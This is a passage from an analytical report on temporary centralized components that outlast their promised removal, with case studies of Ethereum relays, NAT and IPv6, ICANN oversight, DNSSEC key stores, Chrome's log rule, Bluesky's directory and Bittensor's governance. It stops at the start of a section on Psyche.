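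A relay solves this by standing between the two. The current procedure, which covers about 90% of Ethereum's blocks according to mike (2026), in *ePBS, distilled*, is:

1. Builders send complete blocks to the relay, each with a bid for the validator's turn.
2. The validator asks the relay for the highest bid, and gets the price and a summary without the transactions.
3. The validator signs the summary, which commits it to that block.
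4. The relay publishes the full block.

The builder has to trust the relay not to steal its trades. The validator has to trust that the block is valid, the payment is correct and the relay will publish the block. In the worst case described in the original design, every validator used one relay and the relay sent them all bad blocks. The chain could then stop, so validators needed a way to detect this and go back to building their own blocks.

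In *Why run mev-boost?* (June 2022), Flashbots, the company that led the project, called the software "an interim solution" and estimated that a version built into Ethereum's own rules was two years from production. That version would remove the trusted relay.

### Who ran the relays and who paid for them

The original design came with a warning that only a handful of relays might succeed, and only a handful did. In 2023 *Why enshrine Proposer-Builder Separation?* counted six relays, run by five organizations, behind 99% of the blocks sold through the system. The system produced about 90% of all Ethereum blocks, so those five organizations handled roughly 89% of the total. Some of them came under pressure to block certain transactions.

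Relays mostly worked for free, while validators received the bids and builders kept whatever profit was left. In a reply to kydo in *MEV-Boost+/++*, Ethereum researcher Mike Neuder said that some relays had tried and failed to earn money, and that the people who started them generally expected a short-term job and did not plan a business. Several relays, however, belonged to companies that also built blocks, including Flashbots, and those companies could benefit indirectly.

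Relays fit poorly with the prediction that stopgaps last longer when they pay the operator, because they earned little and still outlasted their planned end. Their operators could not build the successor themselves, because it required a change to Ethereum's rules and work from every team that writes Ethereum's software. An unpaid operator may therefore be willing to stop but have nothing to hand over to. The lack of income also made the relays less neutral over time. In mike's view, builders and relays will probably merge because nobody found a good way to fund relays.

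### How the replacement works

The successor is a proposal called EIP-7732, which D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7732*, filed in June 2024. That was about when Flashbots had expected the replacement to be running. It divides each block into a short part from the validator and a long part, with the transactions, from the builder. One 12-second turn goes like this:

1. Before the turn, the builder has registered by depositing at least 1 ether.
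2. The validator collects signed bids. Each contains the fingerprint of a block and the price that the builder will pay.
3. At the start of the turn, the validator publishes its short part with the winning bid inside. About 30,000 other validators vote on it after three seconds.
4. The builder watches those votes. Once it is confident that the short part will stand, it publishes the transactions, by the sixth second.
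5. At the ninth second, a committee of 512 validators votes on whether the transactions arrived on time and whether any large data files that came with them are available. Its members do not check that the transactions are valid.
6. The next validator checks the transactions and decides whether to build on them.

The network takes the price out of the builder's deposit. If the builder never publishes the transactions, the validator still gets paid as long as the validator's short part of the block received at least 60% of the possible votes. The builder is also protected, because nobody sees its trades until the validator has committed to the bid. Ethereum's rules therefore cover the relay's two essential jobs, so neither side has to trust a particular company.

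The design also creates a new problem, because the builder has a few seconds between winning and publishing, during which prices on other markets may move against its trades. If they do, the builder can withhold the transactions and leave the block empty, losing only its bid. Mike is particularly concerned about this because builders will be most tempted to do it when markets are most volatile, which is when users most need the network. The software teams plan to cut off builders who do it, but a builder may also fail to publish for an honest reason, such as too few votes for the validator's part. A relay avoids the problem because it already holds the full block when the validator signs.

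### Whether the replacement is live

EIP-7732 was not live in early December 2026. *EIP-7773* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of twenty main changes in an upgrade called Glamsterdam. Developers activated the upgrade on Sepolia, a test network, on 6 October. They had scheduled it for a second test network, Hoodi, on 26 October, but postponed it four days beforehand (Ethereum Foundation, *Protocol Announcements*, 2026). The Hoodi activation is now set for 15 December, but the main Ethereum network has no date yet (Chowdhary, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, 2026).

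The postponement came from developers' concern about how a change in the price of storing data would affect existing programs, not from the relays. They found roughly 200 issues, reportedly none of them critical, and decided to go ahead without changing the rules. But because all the changes have to go live together, a problem with any of them delays the end of the relays.

The shared upgrade may also be why the replacement is happening at all. *Glamsterdam's Hidden Gem*, a 2025 essay arguing for the proposal, admits that the proposal's original purpose "took a major hit" when researchers realized that it would not remove the incentive to use relays. The essay recommends it anyway because it makes better use of time. Under the current rules, validators must receive and check a whole block within the first four seconds of a twelve-second turn, and the network does neither in the remaining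 eight. Separating the two parts leaves most of the turn for sending and checking transactions, so blocks can be larger. Developers even gave the project's abbreviation, ePBS, a new meaning that no longer referred to builders and proposers, which mike considered misleading.

*The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam*, a personal opinion piece on the blog of Sigma Prime, which writes one of the programs that validators run, opposed including the proposal in the upgrade. It argued that the main gains in speed did not require the new payment system and that choosing one was not urgent. As with IOTA, people who wanted to remove a trusted component got their chance when a change that removed it also offered something more popular. A stopgap can end this way, but when it ends then depends on other people's priorities.

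### Whether relays will survive

Researchers have expected relays to outlive their replacement since at least August 2023, when mike, jon and colleagues (2023), in *Relays in a post-ePBS world*, described the new rules as a default "neutral relay" alongside a continuing private market. The argument is that relays do more than hold blocks safely:

- They find builders for validators, who need to configure only one connection to reach many bidders.
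- They let builders replace or cancel bids as prices change. Decentralized Thoughts (2025) expects continuing demand for this, because the built-in version allows each registered builder a single bid per turn.
- They accept bids that no deposit covers.

Mike expects relays to register as builders under the new rules and keep operating, with payments that rely on trust. EIP-7732 allows this by letting a builder promise to pay the validator separately rather than from its deposit. A few blocks are so valuable that most builders would not want to keep enough money on deposit to cover the payment. In the first half of 2026, the most valuable block paid its validator 568 ether, while the average was about 0.03. The top 0.1% of blocks accounted for a quarter of all payments to validators.

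Those figures make a weaker case for relying on trust for ordinary blocks. Turns ranked below the top 0.1% but within the top 1% paid 0.49 ether on average (calculated from mike's table), so none of the remaining 99% can have paid more. A builder with 2 ether on deposit could cover any single bid in that 99% of turns if it had no other large payments outstanding. Those turns account for 59% of the money. Builders may still prefer to use one method for everything, but a shortage of capital explains that preference only for rare, expensive blocks.

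0xSybil and Pan, in *Trustless payments and relays*, also predict that relays will survive, but argue that the built-in channel will limit what they can do even if few people use it. For example, a relay that lets the winner pay only the second-highest bid must know the best rival offer to do this safely, and bids through the built-in channel can be secret. In their model, the winning bid then almost always comes through that channel, so a relay can no longer impose its pricing rule. In the discussion under mike's post, one participant similarly argued that bids sent over Ethereum's public network would give validators a useful minimum price and a fallback if the relays failed.

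The reply is convincing about the relays' power, but less so about their market share. If all the relays stopped today, validators would have to build their own blocks and lose income. Under the new rules, they could still sell to any registered builder. Relays would then come closer to what Dricot and Pereira call softly uncentralisable, meaning users can stop trusting them without affecting the system. Small builders may gain less, because validators are likely to accept promises of payment only from companies they know. mike expects newcomers to find it harder to enter the market.

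The relays are still an open case, about two and a half years past their expected end. If the upgrade goes live and most payments come out of deposits, the case should be classified as "removed late". If the same few relays carry most blocks and validators still rely on their promises, it will be closer to a replacement in name only. Outsiders will be able to tell which has happened fairly easily, because each bid lists the amount paid from the deposit separately from the amount promised. The main gap is that a validator can get a block privately from a builder and declare it its own, and that sale would not be counted.

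## Case histories from internet protocols

Ethereum's developers can replace the relays for everyone at once, because every validator has to install the same upgrade. The internet has no equivalent, because its networks belong to tens of thousands of organizations that each decide which protocols to run. But some internet stopgaps had a single operator that could switch them off, so we can compare them with one that nobody could end alone.

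### Address translation and the wait for IPv6

Every packet of data on the internet carries the numerical addresses of its sender and its destination. In version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), an address has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. In 1990 the internet was doubling every year, and engineers predicted that one heavily used class of address would run out in 1994, according to *The IPv6 transition* (2024) by APNIC, the registry that hands out addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Engineers then designed a successor, IPv6, which has 128-bit addresses, enough to give every device its own.

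Egevang and Francis (1994), in *The IP Network Address Translator (NAT)*, offered a way to manage until a successor was ready. Different organizations would use the same addresses internally, and a router at the edge of each network would translate them:

1. A machine inside a company has the internal address 10.33.96.5. It sends a packet to 198.76.28.4, an address that is unique on the whole internet.
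2. The company's router replaces the sender's address with 198.76.29.7, one of a small stock of unique addresses that the company holds. It keeps the pairing in a table.
3. The reply arrives at 198.76.29.7. The router looks up the pairing and passes the reply to 10.33.96.5.

This saved addresses because only a few of a company's machines communicated with the outside at any moment. Later translators also changed port numbers, the 16-bit labels that distinguish a machine's connections, which saved far more addresses by letting many machines share one at the same time.

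Egevang and Francis presented NAT as temporary relief and warned that its faults "make it inappropriate as a long term solution". The main fault was that some programs wrote an address inside the message itself, where the router might not find it. File transfer programs did this in ordinary text. If the new address had more characters than the old one, the router also had to correct the numbering of all the data that followed. If a program encrypted the message, the router could not correct the address. By 2000, NAT was becoming widespread despite these warnings, according to a memo from the Network Working Group.

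NAT spread more easily than IPv6 because a company could install it alone and benefit immediately. IPv4-only machines cannot communicate directly with IPv6-only machines, so early adopters of IPv6 had to keep IPv4 as well and gained little until others followed. This is the pattern in Arthur's model of lock-in.

Programmers also adapted to NAT. An outside machine normally can't start a connection to a machine behind NAT, but this matters little if people mostly use their devices to contact large servers. *IP Addresses Through 2025* (Huston, 2026) describes how the internet moved to this arrangement during the 1990s, and how services that could not work behind NAT fell out of use. More than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion advertised IPv4 addresses. The shortage that was supposed to push everyone to IPv6 became much less urgent.

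NAT is an interim component, but it does not create a trusted party in the sense used here. Homes and companies usually own their translators, so no central operator can shut everyone out. Some internet providers also translate addresses for many customers, but those customers already depend on the provider for their connection. NAT does make other trusted parties more useful, because two people behind translators usually need somebody else's server to set up a direct connection.

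In 2026, about half of internet users can use IPv6. Network World's *IPv6 may briefly have accounted for more than half of internet traffic* (2026) reports that Google's measurements briefly reached 50.1% on 28 March. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports APNIC's own April figure as 42%, and suggests that most of the difference arises because APNIC weights each country by its number of internet users. A reader replied that Google cannot measure China and that the true share could be 65–75%, but APNIC counts China and still gets a lower figure than Google.

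Another reader calculated that both measures have risen by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018. If that continued, everyone would have IPv6 by about 2041 on Google's figures or 2043 on APNIC's. *IPv6 Transition* (Huston, 2024) similarly extended the trend to 2045. These dates are rough, because the last networks may be the hardest to change, or may give up IPv4 quickly once few others need it.

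APNIC rejects the idea that slow IPv6 adoption is a failure. Older providers had already paid for IPv4 networks and wanted a return on them, while newer ones, such as Reliance Jio in India, often found it cheaper to build on IPv6. This account is reasonable, but it also explains why the transition could stall for years without anyone making a mistake. Organizations can also sell IPv4 addresses. Transfer records since 2012 cover about 342 million of them, though some changed hands more than once. IPv4 addresses would lose value if IPv6 replaced IPv4, which gives their owners a mild reason not to hurry.

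The address shortage can still push an organization to adopt IPv6 when it runs out of the private addresses it uses behind NAT. Large AI clusters, for example, can use up their internal IPv4 addresses before they run out of processors or electricity. *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in November that Google had therefore begun offering IPv6-only machines on its Kubernetes Engine, a service for running programs across many computers. Google could do this inside its own data centres without waiting for the rest of the internet. But these machines still need a translator to reach services that have only IPv4, so some form of translation will probably last as long as IPv4 does.

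NAT was meant to be removed once a long-term solution arrived. Engineers published one, IPv6, in the 1990s, but they could not make anyone use it. NAT is therefore long overdue for removal, and nobody can either remove it or declare it permanent. Using it was still probably right, because it let the internet keep growing before IPv6 was ready, and many people would otherwise have had no connection at all.

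### United States oversight of names and numbers

Unlike NAT, US government oversight of the internet's central records had an operator that could end it. In the 1990s Jon Postel, who had written the timetable for .arpa, ran IANA, which handed out blocks of addresses, under a contract with DARPA. The company Network Solutions registered domain names under an agreement with another US agency. It also ran the main root server, which held the master list of top-level domains such as .com.

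In June 1998 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published *Management of Internet Names and Addresses*, a policy paper known as the White Paper. The White Paper argued that as the internet became commercial and international, it was less appropriate for US research agencies to direct and pay for the management of names and addresses. A new non-profit corporation would take over, and it became ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers.

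The government weakened its deadline before the transition began. Its draft, published that January, would have ended US involvement "in no event later than" 30 September 2000. The final paper still called this an "outside" date, but only "to the extent that the new corporation is established and operationally stable". It set no test of stability, so the government could decide whether the condition had been met. The paper also stated that it did not have the force of law.

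The US government recognized ICANN in November 1998 and gave it a contract for IANA's work on 9 February 2000. RIPE's *Status of Transition from USG*, a presentation to European network operators, listed the contract's purpose as completing the transfer. In practice, the contract prolonged government oversight. ICANN did the daily work, but the Commerce Department kept renewing the arrangement and had to approve changes to the master list.

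The government had good reasons for caution. It had said it would be irresponsible to leave before the new system was stable. In a 1999 letter to Congress, the Department of Commerce agreed that ICANN, then less than a year old, needed protection against "capture by a self-interested faction". If one company or government took over the body that controls the internet's names, it could do a lot of damage.

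But by 2005, concern about an untested corporation no longer fully explained the delay. That June, the Commerce Department announced that the United States would keep its historic role in approving changes to the master list. The announcement came close to declaring the temporary arrangement permanent. Other countries were demanding a larger share of control, and the government probably saw its role as protection against those demands. It gave up very little by keeping the role, and nobody outside the United States could force it to leave.

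Political pressure increased after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of US surveillance of the internet. That October, the leaders of ICANN, the main standards bodies and the address registries jointly called for faster internationalization of ICANN and IANA. The surveillance did not depend on the oversight contract, but it made US stewardship of the internet much harder to defend. In March 2014 the US government announced that it intended to hand over its role, and told ICANN to gather proposals. This time it published criteria, one of which ruled out any plan that put governments in charge.

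NTIA found in June 2016 that the proposed plan met the criteria, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Meeting the published criteria had taken 27 months, after nearly 16 years with only a vague condition. The criteria explain only part of the difference, because by 2014 ICANN had far more experience and the government wanted to leave. Still, the criteria made it clear to everyone what work remained, and made it more awkward for the government to keep postponing.

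Once NTIA had approved the plan, it only had to let the contract expire. Opponents in Congress tried to prevent this, and four states sued, but on 30 September 2016 a federal judge refused to intervene. Oversight ended the next day, sixteen years after the "outside" date. ICANN still coordinates the names and numbers centrally, but the case belongs under "removed late" because the White Paper had promised to end only the government's role.

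### Two stores of keys for secure DNS

The domain name system originally had no way to prove that an answer was genuine. Its security extension, *DNSSEC*, adds digital signatures, which a program can check if it has the right key. For a name in .se, Sweden's domain, .se publishes a signed record that identifies the name's key, and the root of the naming system publishes one that identifies the key of .se. A program that has the root's key can therefore check everything below it, provided each level has signed its records.

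The DNS root was not signed until July 2010. Sweden and a few others had already signed their domains, but programs had no automatic way to find the keys, so two organizations set up stores of them. Users had to trust the operator of whichever store they used, because a false key could have made forged records look genuine.

ICANN ran one of them, the Interim Trust Anchor Repository. (A *trust anchor* is a key that a program accepts without anyone else vouching for it.) Its board approved the project on 30 April 2008 "as an interim measure" until the root was signed (ICANN, *Authorization of Creation of DS Key registry for Top Level Domain DNSSEC*, 2008). When the service opened to the public in February 2009, ICANN (2009) said it had put "interim" in the name to emphasize that the service was not permanent. At first the repository held keys for Brazil, the Czech Republic, Sweden and eleven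 test domains, according to DNS-OARC, an association of name server operators.

The other store, dlv.isc.org, belonged to the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which develops BIND, a widely used name server program. A program using DNSSEC Lookaside Validation (DLV) looked for a name's key there if it could not find a complete chain of signatures for that name.

| | ICANN's repository | ISC's DLV registry |
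|---|---|---|
| Operator's control over the successor | ICANN helped to run the root | ISC could not sign other organizations' domains |
| Who published keys there | Operators of top-level domains | Owners of any signed domain without a complete chain |
| How programs used it | Administrators imported a list | BIND 9 and Unbound, another name server program, could look up keys automatically |
| Exit condition | A signed root | Signed domains at every level above the user's, and registrars that would pass on keys |
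| End | January 2011 | Emptied on 30 September 2017 |

The repository closed on schedule. The root was signed on 15 July 2010, and IANA's *End of life notice for Interim Trust Anchor Repository* (2010) followed on 4 November. ICANN's record of the board decision also gives November as the closing date, but IANA's *Interim Trust Anchor Repository* says the service finally shut down in January 2011. The January date is consistent with a closing message from ICANN, which reported that the last top-level domains had moved their keys to the root. The repository had supported more than a hundred listings in two years.

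DLV lasted almost seven years longer than the repository, but the two did not serve quite the same needs. A signed root did everything the repository had been needed for. It did not help the owner of a name if the top-level domain above it was unsigned, or if the registrar, the company that sold the name, would not pass on the owner's key. *Moving DNSSEC Lookaside Validation (DLV) to Historic Status* (Mekking and Mahoney, 2020) reports that 1,389 of 1,531 top-level domains had a secure link from the root in May 2019, which left 142 without one nearly nine years after the root was signed.

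DLV also made its own exit condition harder to meet. Mekking and Mahoney, who both worked at ISC, pointed out that it reduced the pressure on domains to sign and on registrars to accept keys. If ISC had waited to close the registry until no domain needed it, the registry itself could have prolonged the wait. NAT had a similar effect on IPv6, because a stopgap that works well reduces the pressure to build its successor.

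ISC could end DLV because the remaining users had relatively little to lose. Without it, programs would treat their domain names as having no security signature, but people could still reach them. ISC replaced the registry with a signed empty list because switching off the server could have caused errors. Programs that still looked there would get a valid response showing that it held no key. Mekking and Mahoney give no count of the programs that kept sending queries after 2017, but they say it was very unlikely that anyone still relied on DLV by 2020, because no well-known registry was left.

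The last step was formal retirement, which the steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards, approved in November 2019. IESG's *Document Action* (2019) called DLV "a useful transition mechanism", and the IETF published the final document in March 2020. Neither store appears to have earned its operator much, so this pair offers little evidence about the prediction that income keeps stopgaps alive. It gives some support to the prediction about dependents, because ICANN had to move a limited number of organizations it already worked with, whereas DLV's users had to wait for hundreds of domains and registrars to act.

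### Chrome's Google-log rule

Websites use certificates, issued by companies called certificate authorities, to prove their identity to browsers. If an authority mistakenly gives a bank's certificate to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency makes such mistakes visible by having authorities record certificates in public logs. A log gives the authority a signed receipt, and the browser checks for receipts when somebody visits the site.

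Google's Chrome browser required all public certificates issued after 30 April 2018 to come with receipts from public logs, according to the US government page *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*. At least one receipt had to come from a Google-run log, and another from a different operator's log. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, attributes the rule to a shortage of log operators in the early days. Under the rule, no authority could issue a normal certificate for Chrome if Google's logs were unavailable. A commenter in the forum thread *Security Research* recalled that this had happened to Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, on 30 November 2018.

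Google prepared publicly for the removal. In 2021 Chrome began auditing receipts, checking that logs contained the certificates they had promised to record. The security company Hardenize reported around that time that Google expected the audits to make it possible to drop its own logs from the requirements. Google also made Chrome's list of logs updatable without a new version of the browser, so it could respond faster when a log failed.

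*Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced on 10 February 2022 that the rule would end for certificates issued from 15 April. Authorities would instead need receipts from at least two different log operators, neither of which had to be Google. Anyone already using one Google log and one non-Google log would not need to change anything.

One participant asked what would happen to people with older versions of Chrome, which would still expect a receipt from Google. O'Brien replied that those versions would stop checking for receipts shortly before the change. Stopgaps often survive because old software still depends on them, and Google's approach avoided this problem. It let every authority change on the same day, although people who did not update lost the protection of the logs altogether.

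The removal ended the system's dependence on Google's logs, but Google kept its authority over the rules. Its current policy still requires two log operators "as recognized by Chrome", so Google decides which operators count. Google also built the auditing system, which at first covered only people who already shared browsing information with the company. This kind of control is hard to avoid in a browser, since somebody has to choose what it accepts, but users can switch to a different one.

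Chrome's team used the same approach again in 2025, when it accepted a new type of log. It required each certificate to have a receipt from at least one log of the older type, and said from the start that it wanted to drop this rule as soon as possible. Nearly nine months later, DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping it. By then, three operators were running approved logs of the new type on two different programs, and many of the organizations that monitor logs could read them. DeBlasio estimated that mid-March 2026 was the earliest that certificate authorities could rely entirely on the new logs.

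Google had little reason to delay in either case. Other companies could share the work by running their own logs, and Google controlled the browser that enforced the rule, so it did not have to persuade every website. These conditions favour removing a stopgap, so Chrome's record is weak evidence of how companies generally behave.

### Bluesky's identity directory

Bluesky is a social network built on an open protocol, the AT Protocol, that lets people move their accounts between hosts. Each account has a permanent identifier, usually one that starts with "did:plc:". A central directory records the account's current name and host, and the keys that control the account. PLC originally stood for "placeholder", and Bluesky's early documentation said the company hoped to replace this system with something less centralized.

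Bluesky Social, the company behind the network, has run the directory from the beginning. It cannot secretly transfer an account to somebody else, because the account's own keys must sign each change. But it could make it hard for people to leave Bluesky for another host by refusing to publish a change or taking the directory offline.

In September 2025 Bluesky announced that it would support an independent organization to run the directory. The announcement, *Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization* (2025), expanded PLC as "Public Ledger of Credentials", which led Mora (2025) to suggest on a standards mailing list that maybe PLC "doesn't mean placeholder anymore". The new name is weak evidence that the directory has become permanent, and Bluesky wrote in the same announcement that it did not expect either the new organization or a single global directory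 to be the final arrangement. Bluesky was therefore still promising a successor, but it gave no date and did not describe what the successor would be.

The organization now exists as a Swiss association, a legal form with no owners or shareholders. By 28 September 2026, it had adopted a statute and opened a bank account but had not taken over the directory. Its next major task was to prepare to take over the directory's assets and operations (PLC Organization, 2026). According to its website, over 40 million accounts rely on the directory.

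Bluesky will have some influence over the association even after a transfer. One of the five board members works for the company and another is a very small investor in it. The other three have worked on internet security and governance elsewhere, so the company does not have a majority. The association's money has so far come from Bluesky, but the association intends to find other sources, which matters because a body with one donor may find it hard to disagree with that donor.

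Bluesky's software also gives it influence. Microcosm, a developer who writes about the network, argues that a directory should run Bluesky's own code because developers treat that code as more authoritative than the written specification. Bluesky also initially holds the keys of people who join through its app. This lets users recover an account by email if they forget their password, and they can replace the keys with their own. If they don't, Bluesky can still sign changes to their accounts, no matter who runs the directory.

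If the transfer goes ahead, it will replace one interim component with another, which this report defines as a replacement in name. That label would be a little harsh, because Bluesky would no longer be able to close the directory or block changes by itself. This would be a more important change than the one IOTA made with its committee of validators, in which the old operator kept a veto. The promise of a less centralized design would still be unfulfilled.

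### What standards bodies can do

The IETF wrote the specifications for IPv6 and DNSSEC, but it could not make anyone use them. Nottingham argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (December 2023) that this is a general limit on standards bodies. Companies adopt standards voluntarily, and centralized services often win for reasons that engineers don't control, such as lower costs at scale. The memo represents Nottingham's own view, not an IETF consensus.

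Nottingham defines centralization as one party or a small group having exclusive power to observe, capture, control or profit from an internet function. Sometimes this is necessary, as with addresses and domain names, which have to be unique and so need one agreed record of who holds them. Nottingham then recommends governing the central point well, for instance through a body that represents the groups affected by that point, as ICANN does. Such a body is difficult to set up and can still come under the control of the interests it is supposed to govern.

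Elsewhere, a standards body can make it easier for users to leave. It can write a specification complete enough that users can change suppliers without losing important functions, and simple enough that several companies can afford to implement it. It can also limit what intermediaries can do. Networks used to insert machines into web connections, and even those meant only to store copies of popular pages could read and alter everything that passed through. Encryption reduced this. One end of the connection now has to add the intermediary, which sees only basic routing information.

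These measures are much easier to take before a stopgap has many users. Bluesky's protocol uses signed account changes, so moving the directory to a new operator should not require 40 million people to do anything. NAT was useful because it worked with the machines people already had, so Egevang and Francis had less freedom.

Nottingham opposes requiring every new standard to include a section on centralization. Engineers often lack the economic and legal knowledge to judge claims about centralization, and a competitor could use such claims to block a useful proposal. These objections apply less to the Internet Architecture Board's 2002 request for exit plans, which raised technical questions that engineers are well placed to answer. But an exit plan would not have been enough to end reliance on NAT, which already had a clear successor.

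Nottingham expects more from the law, which can force a dominant company to let its users communicate with people on other services. Standards bodies could then provide the technical rules, and if they don't, regulators may get them from someone who understands the internet less. The main difficulty is finding someone the law can be applied to. Legislators could order a company like Google or Bluesky to open up a service it controls, but to remove address translation they would have to change the behaviour of millions of separate owners.

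## Central services in AI tooling

Builders of AI networks and tools have made promises similar to IOTA's and Bluesky's, but more recently. The oldest dated promise among the cases below is from July 2023, and one of the services opened only in September 2025. A central AI service still running in 2026 could therefore end in any of the five ways, but outsiders can already check whether its operator's control has grown or shrunk since the promise.

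### Bittensor's block producers

The Bittensor network pays people in its own currency, TAO, for work such as training AI models or running them for customers. The work happens in subnets, each devoted to one kind of task. "Miners" in a subnet do the task, and "validators" rank the results. A blockchain called Subtensor records the rankings and calculates everyone's pay. Anyone with enough money and skill can start a subnet or compete in one.

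The founders promoted this openness as an alternative to OpenAI, which they compared to AOL, the internet provider that acted as a gatekeeper in the 1990s. But the Opentensor Foundation, the non-profit that created Bittensor, controlled the blockchain. In a July 2023 presentation, Bittensor (2023) wrote that the foundation "aims to slowly release control of the protocol as the network matures". The promise had no date, and the foundation would judge when the network was mature, much as the IOTA Foundation was to judge when it understood the Tangle.

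The foundation also controls block production. Only machines on an approved list can add blocks to Subtensor, and a block becomes final once more than two-thirds of their voting weight supports it. According to Bittensor's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, last edited in January 2026, the foundation produces and finalizes the blocks itself. A two-thirds rule normally protects users from a dishonest minority of block producers. If the foundation runs all the machines, the rule protects users only from breakdowns, and the foundation can ignore a transaction or stop the chain.

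Bittensor's foundation stopped the chain in July 2024, when a thief began emptying users' wallets. The foundation noticed unusual transfers after 20 minutes and cut the chain off from the rest of the network 15 minutes later, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024). The thief had taken about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million, and might have taken more if nobody could have halted the network. But the halt also stopped all other users from making transactions, and the chain was still closed about 35 hours after the last transaction.

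The thief had got in through another central service, PyPI, where Python programmers download software. Someone had uploaded a fake version of Bittensor's package that stole users' keys. The foundation had promised to give up the component that helped contain the attack, but nobody had promised to replace PyPI.

The planned successor for block production is *nominated proof of stake*, in which TAO holders would back candidates with their coins and the candidates with enough backing would produce the blocks. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* gives a target of roughly a year for the change but calls this a planning estimate. Bittensor's February 2026 roadmap is more useful to outsiders because it names two specific obstacles.

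One is the MEV Shield, which the network gained only in December 2025. It limits MEV by encrypting transactions until they are in a block, and it relies on a single key held by the validator that produces the block. This is acceptable while the foundation approves every validator, but a stranger with the key could read the orders and trade on them. The developers must therefore redesign the shield before opening block production to others. The shield solved a problem for users, but it also made the central validators harder to replace. Applying the Internet Architecture Board's first test, whether people extend a short-term fix to other problems, would have revealed this.

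The other obstacle is that, as with Ethereum's relays, the work pays so little that few people may want to take it over. The foundation expects the new validators roughly to break even at first, and hopes to attract enthusiasts. Income therefore doesn't explain why the foundation still produces blocks.

### Who can change Bittensor's rules

The foundation also controls *sudo*, a permission to change any of the chain's rules, including the list of approved block producers. Electing block producers would not by itself end the foundation's control, because whoever holds sudo could change the rules back. The February roadmap therefore requires the foundation to hand over block production, sudo and governance together.

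Bittensor's developers have changed the arrangements for sudo at least twice and have designed a third change:

| Period | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|
| Before the first reform | Whoever holds one sudo key |
| Documentation from December 2024 | One member of the Triumvirate, a group of three foundation employees, with the support of a majority of the Senate, a body of up to twelve large validators |
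| Mid-2026 | Two of the Triumvirate's three key holders |
| Planned | Two of the three Triumvirate members, unless a majority of up to 32 large validators and subnet owners object within a day or two |

The 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance* presented the Senate as the first stage in a move to community ownership. By mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate's vote and the code behind it, as the newer version of *Governance* confirms. The Senate's replacement was not running. Control therefore moved back toward the foundation after the first stage of the handover.

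Buterin's assumption that each key holder has a 10% chance of being broken allows a rough estimate of how much protection the Senate added. Without the Senate, an attacker needs at least two of the three Triumvirate members. The chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, about ten times the figure for a seven-member rollup council at stage 0. With the Senate, an attacker would have needed at least one Triumvirate member, a 27.1% chance, and a Senate majority. The combined chance was about 0.0014% if all twelve Senate seats were filled and about 0.76% if only three were. The calculation treats failures as independent, which is doubtful for three people chosen by the same foundation. Even so, by either estimate, dropping the Senate made a takeover considerably easier.

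In April 2026, a departing developer named Dare publicly called the arrangement "decentralization theatre" and accused Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, of controlling the Triumvirate and making changes whenever he liked. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reported that TAO's price fell from $332 to $254. Steeves did not directly rebut the accusation, and announced plans for a new way of owning subnets. Bittensor's documentation supports the claim of central control, since the foundation appointed all three key holders, but it does not show that Steeves directs them. The foundation describes them as trusted developers acting as stewards for the community.

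In the same month, another company, Latent 11, took over the foundation's code. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reported that Steeves had stepped back to an ordinary role in February and that no central body could override decisions any more. The last claim is wrong, because the holders of the three keys still controlled every upgrade, including any that Latent 11 wrote.

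Whoever has that authority influences where a lot of money goes. The network issues 3,600 TAO a day, worth about $870,000 at April's price of around $242. In December 2025 the developers changed how the chain divides new TAO among subnets, so that a subnet's share depended on how much TAO people moved into or out of it. Even if the foundation earns nothing from the power to make such changes, other people have strong reasons to care who gets that power next.

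According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, the founder's 2026 roadmap scheduled the new governance system for "this summer" and described a first version of the code as complete. On 11 June, Taostats' *Governance* noted that the code was not final and had not reached even a development network. Eight days later, someone edited a draft of Bittensor's *Governance* to describe the system as live from 24 June. It did not go live then, and Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated on 3 August, still carried a warning that the main network did not use it. Because documentation can be wrong about a handover, it is safer to check the chain itself.

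The planned system would work as follows:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. The three Triumvirate members have seven days to vote, and two must agree.
3. Up to 16 large validators and 16 subnet owners then review the change. The review lasts 24 hours, or up to two days if enough of them object.
4. If at least 75% approve, the change takes effect immediately. If at least 51% object, it is cancelled. Otherwise it takes effect when the review ends.

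This would let outsiders veto a change, but only if they notice it in time. L2BEAT requires a stage 2 rollup to give its users 30 days' notice of most upgrades, so a day or two is very short. The Triumvirate would also keep its own veto, as the IOTA Foundation did in 2023. Outsiders could not replace its members without its consent, because changing them would also need two of the three votes.

The February draft gave outsiders more power. Each group of 16 reviewers could replace one Triumvirate member every six months, and nine reviewers in either group could cancel a change. In the August version, reviewers can no longer replace members, and the two groups vote together, so cancelling a change takes 17 of 32 votes. Both revisions favoured the people who already held the keys, although the designers may have had good reasons for them, and the February draft had left some details of the voting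 open.

Bittensor's case is still unresolved more than three years after the promise. The foundation is working on a successor to the Senate, and some caution is justified when introducing an untested voting system to a network this valuable. But that does not explain why the Senate had to be removed before its replacement was ready.

### Screening participants in Psyche

Training a large AI model usually requires many processors in one place because they constantly exchange data. Psyche, a system from the AI company Nous Research, is meant to let people train a model together over the internet. It builds on DisTrO, a method that reduces the data processors have to exchange by several orders of magnitude, according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*. A program on the Solana blockchain coordinates the training by keeping the list of participants and moving them all from one step to the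 next.

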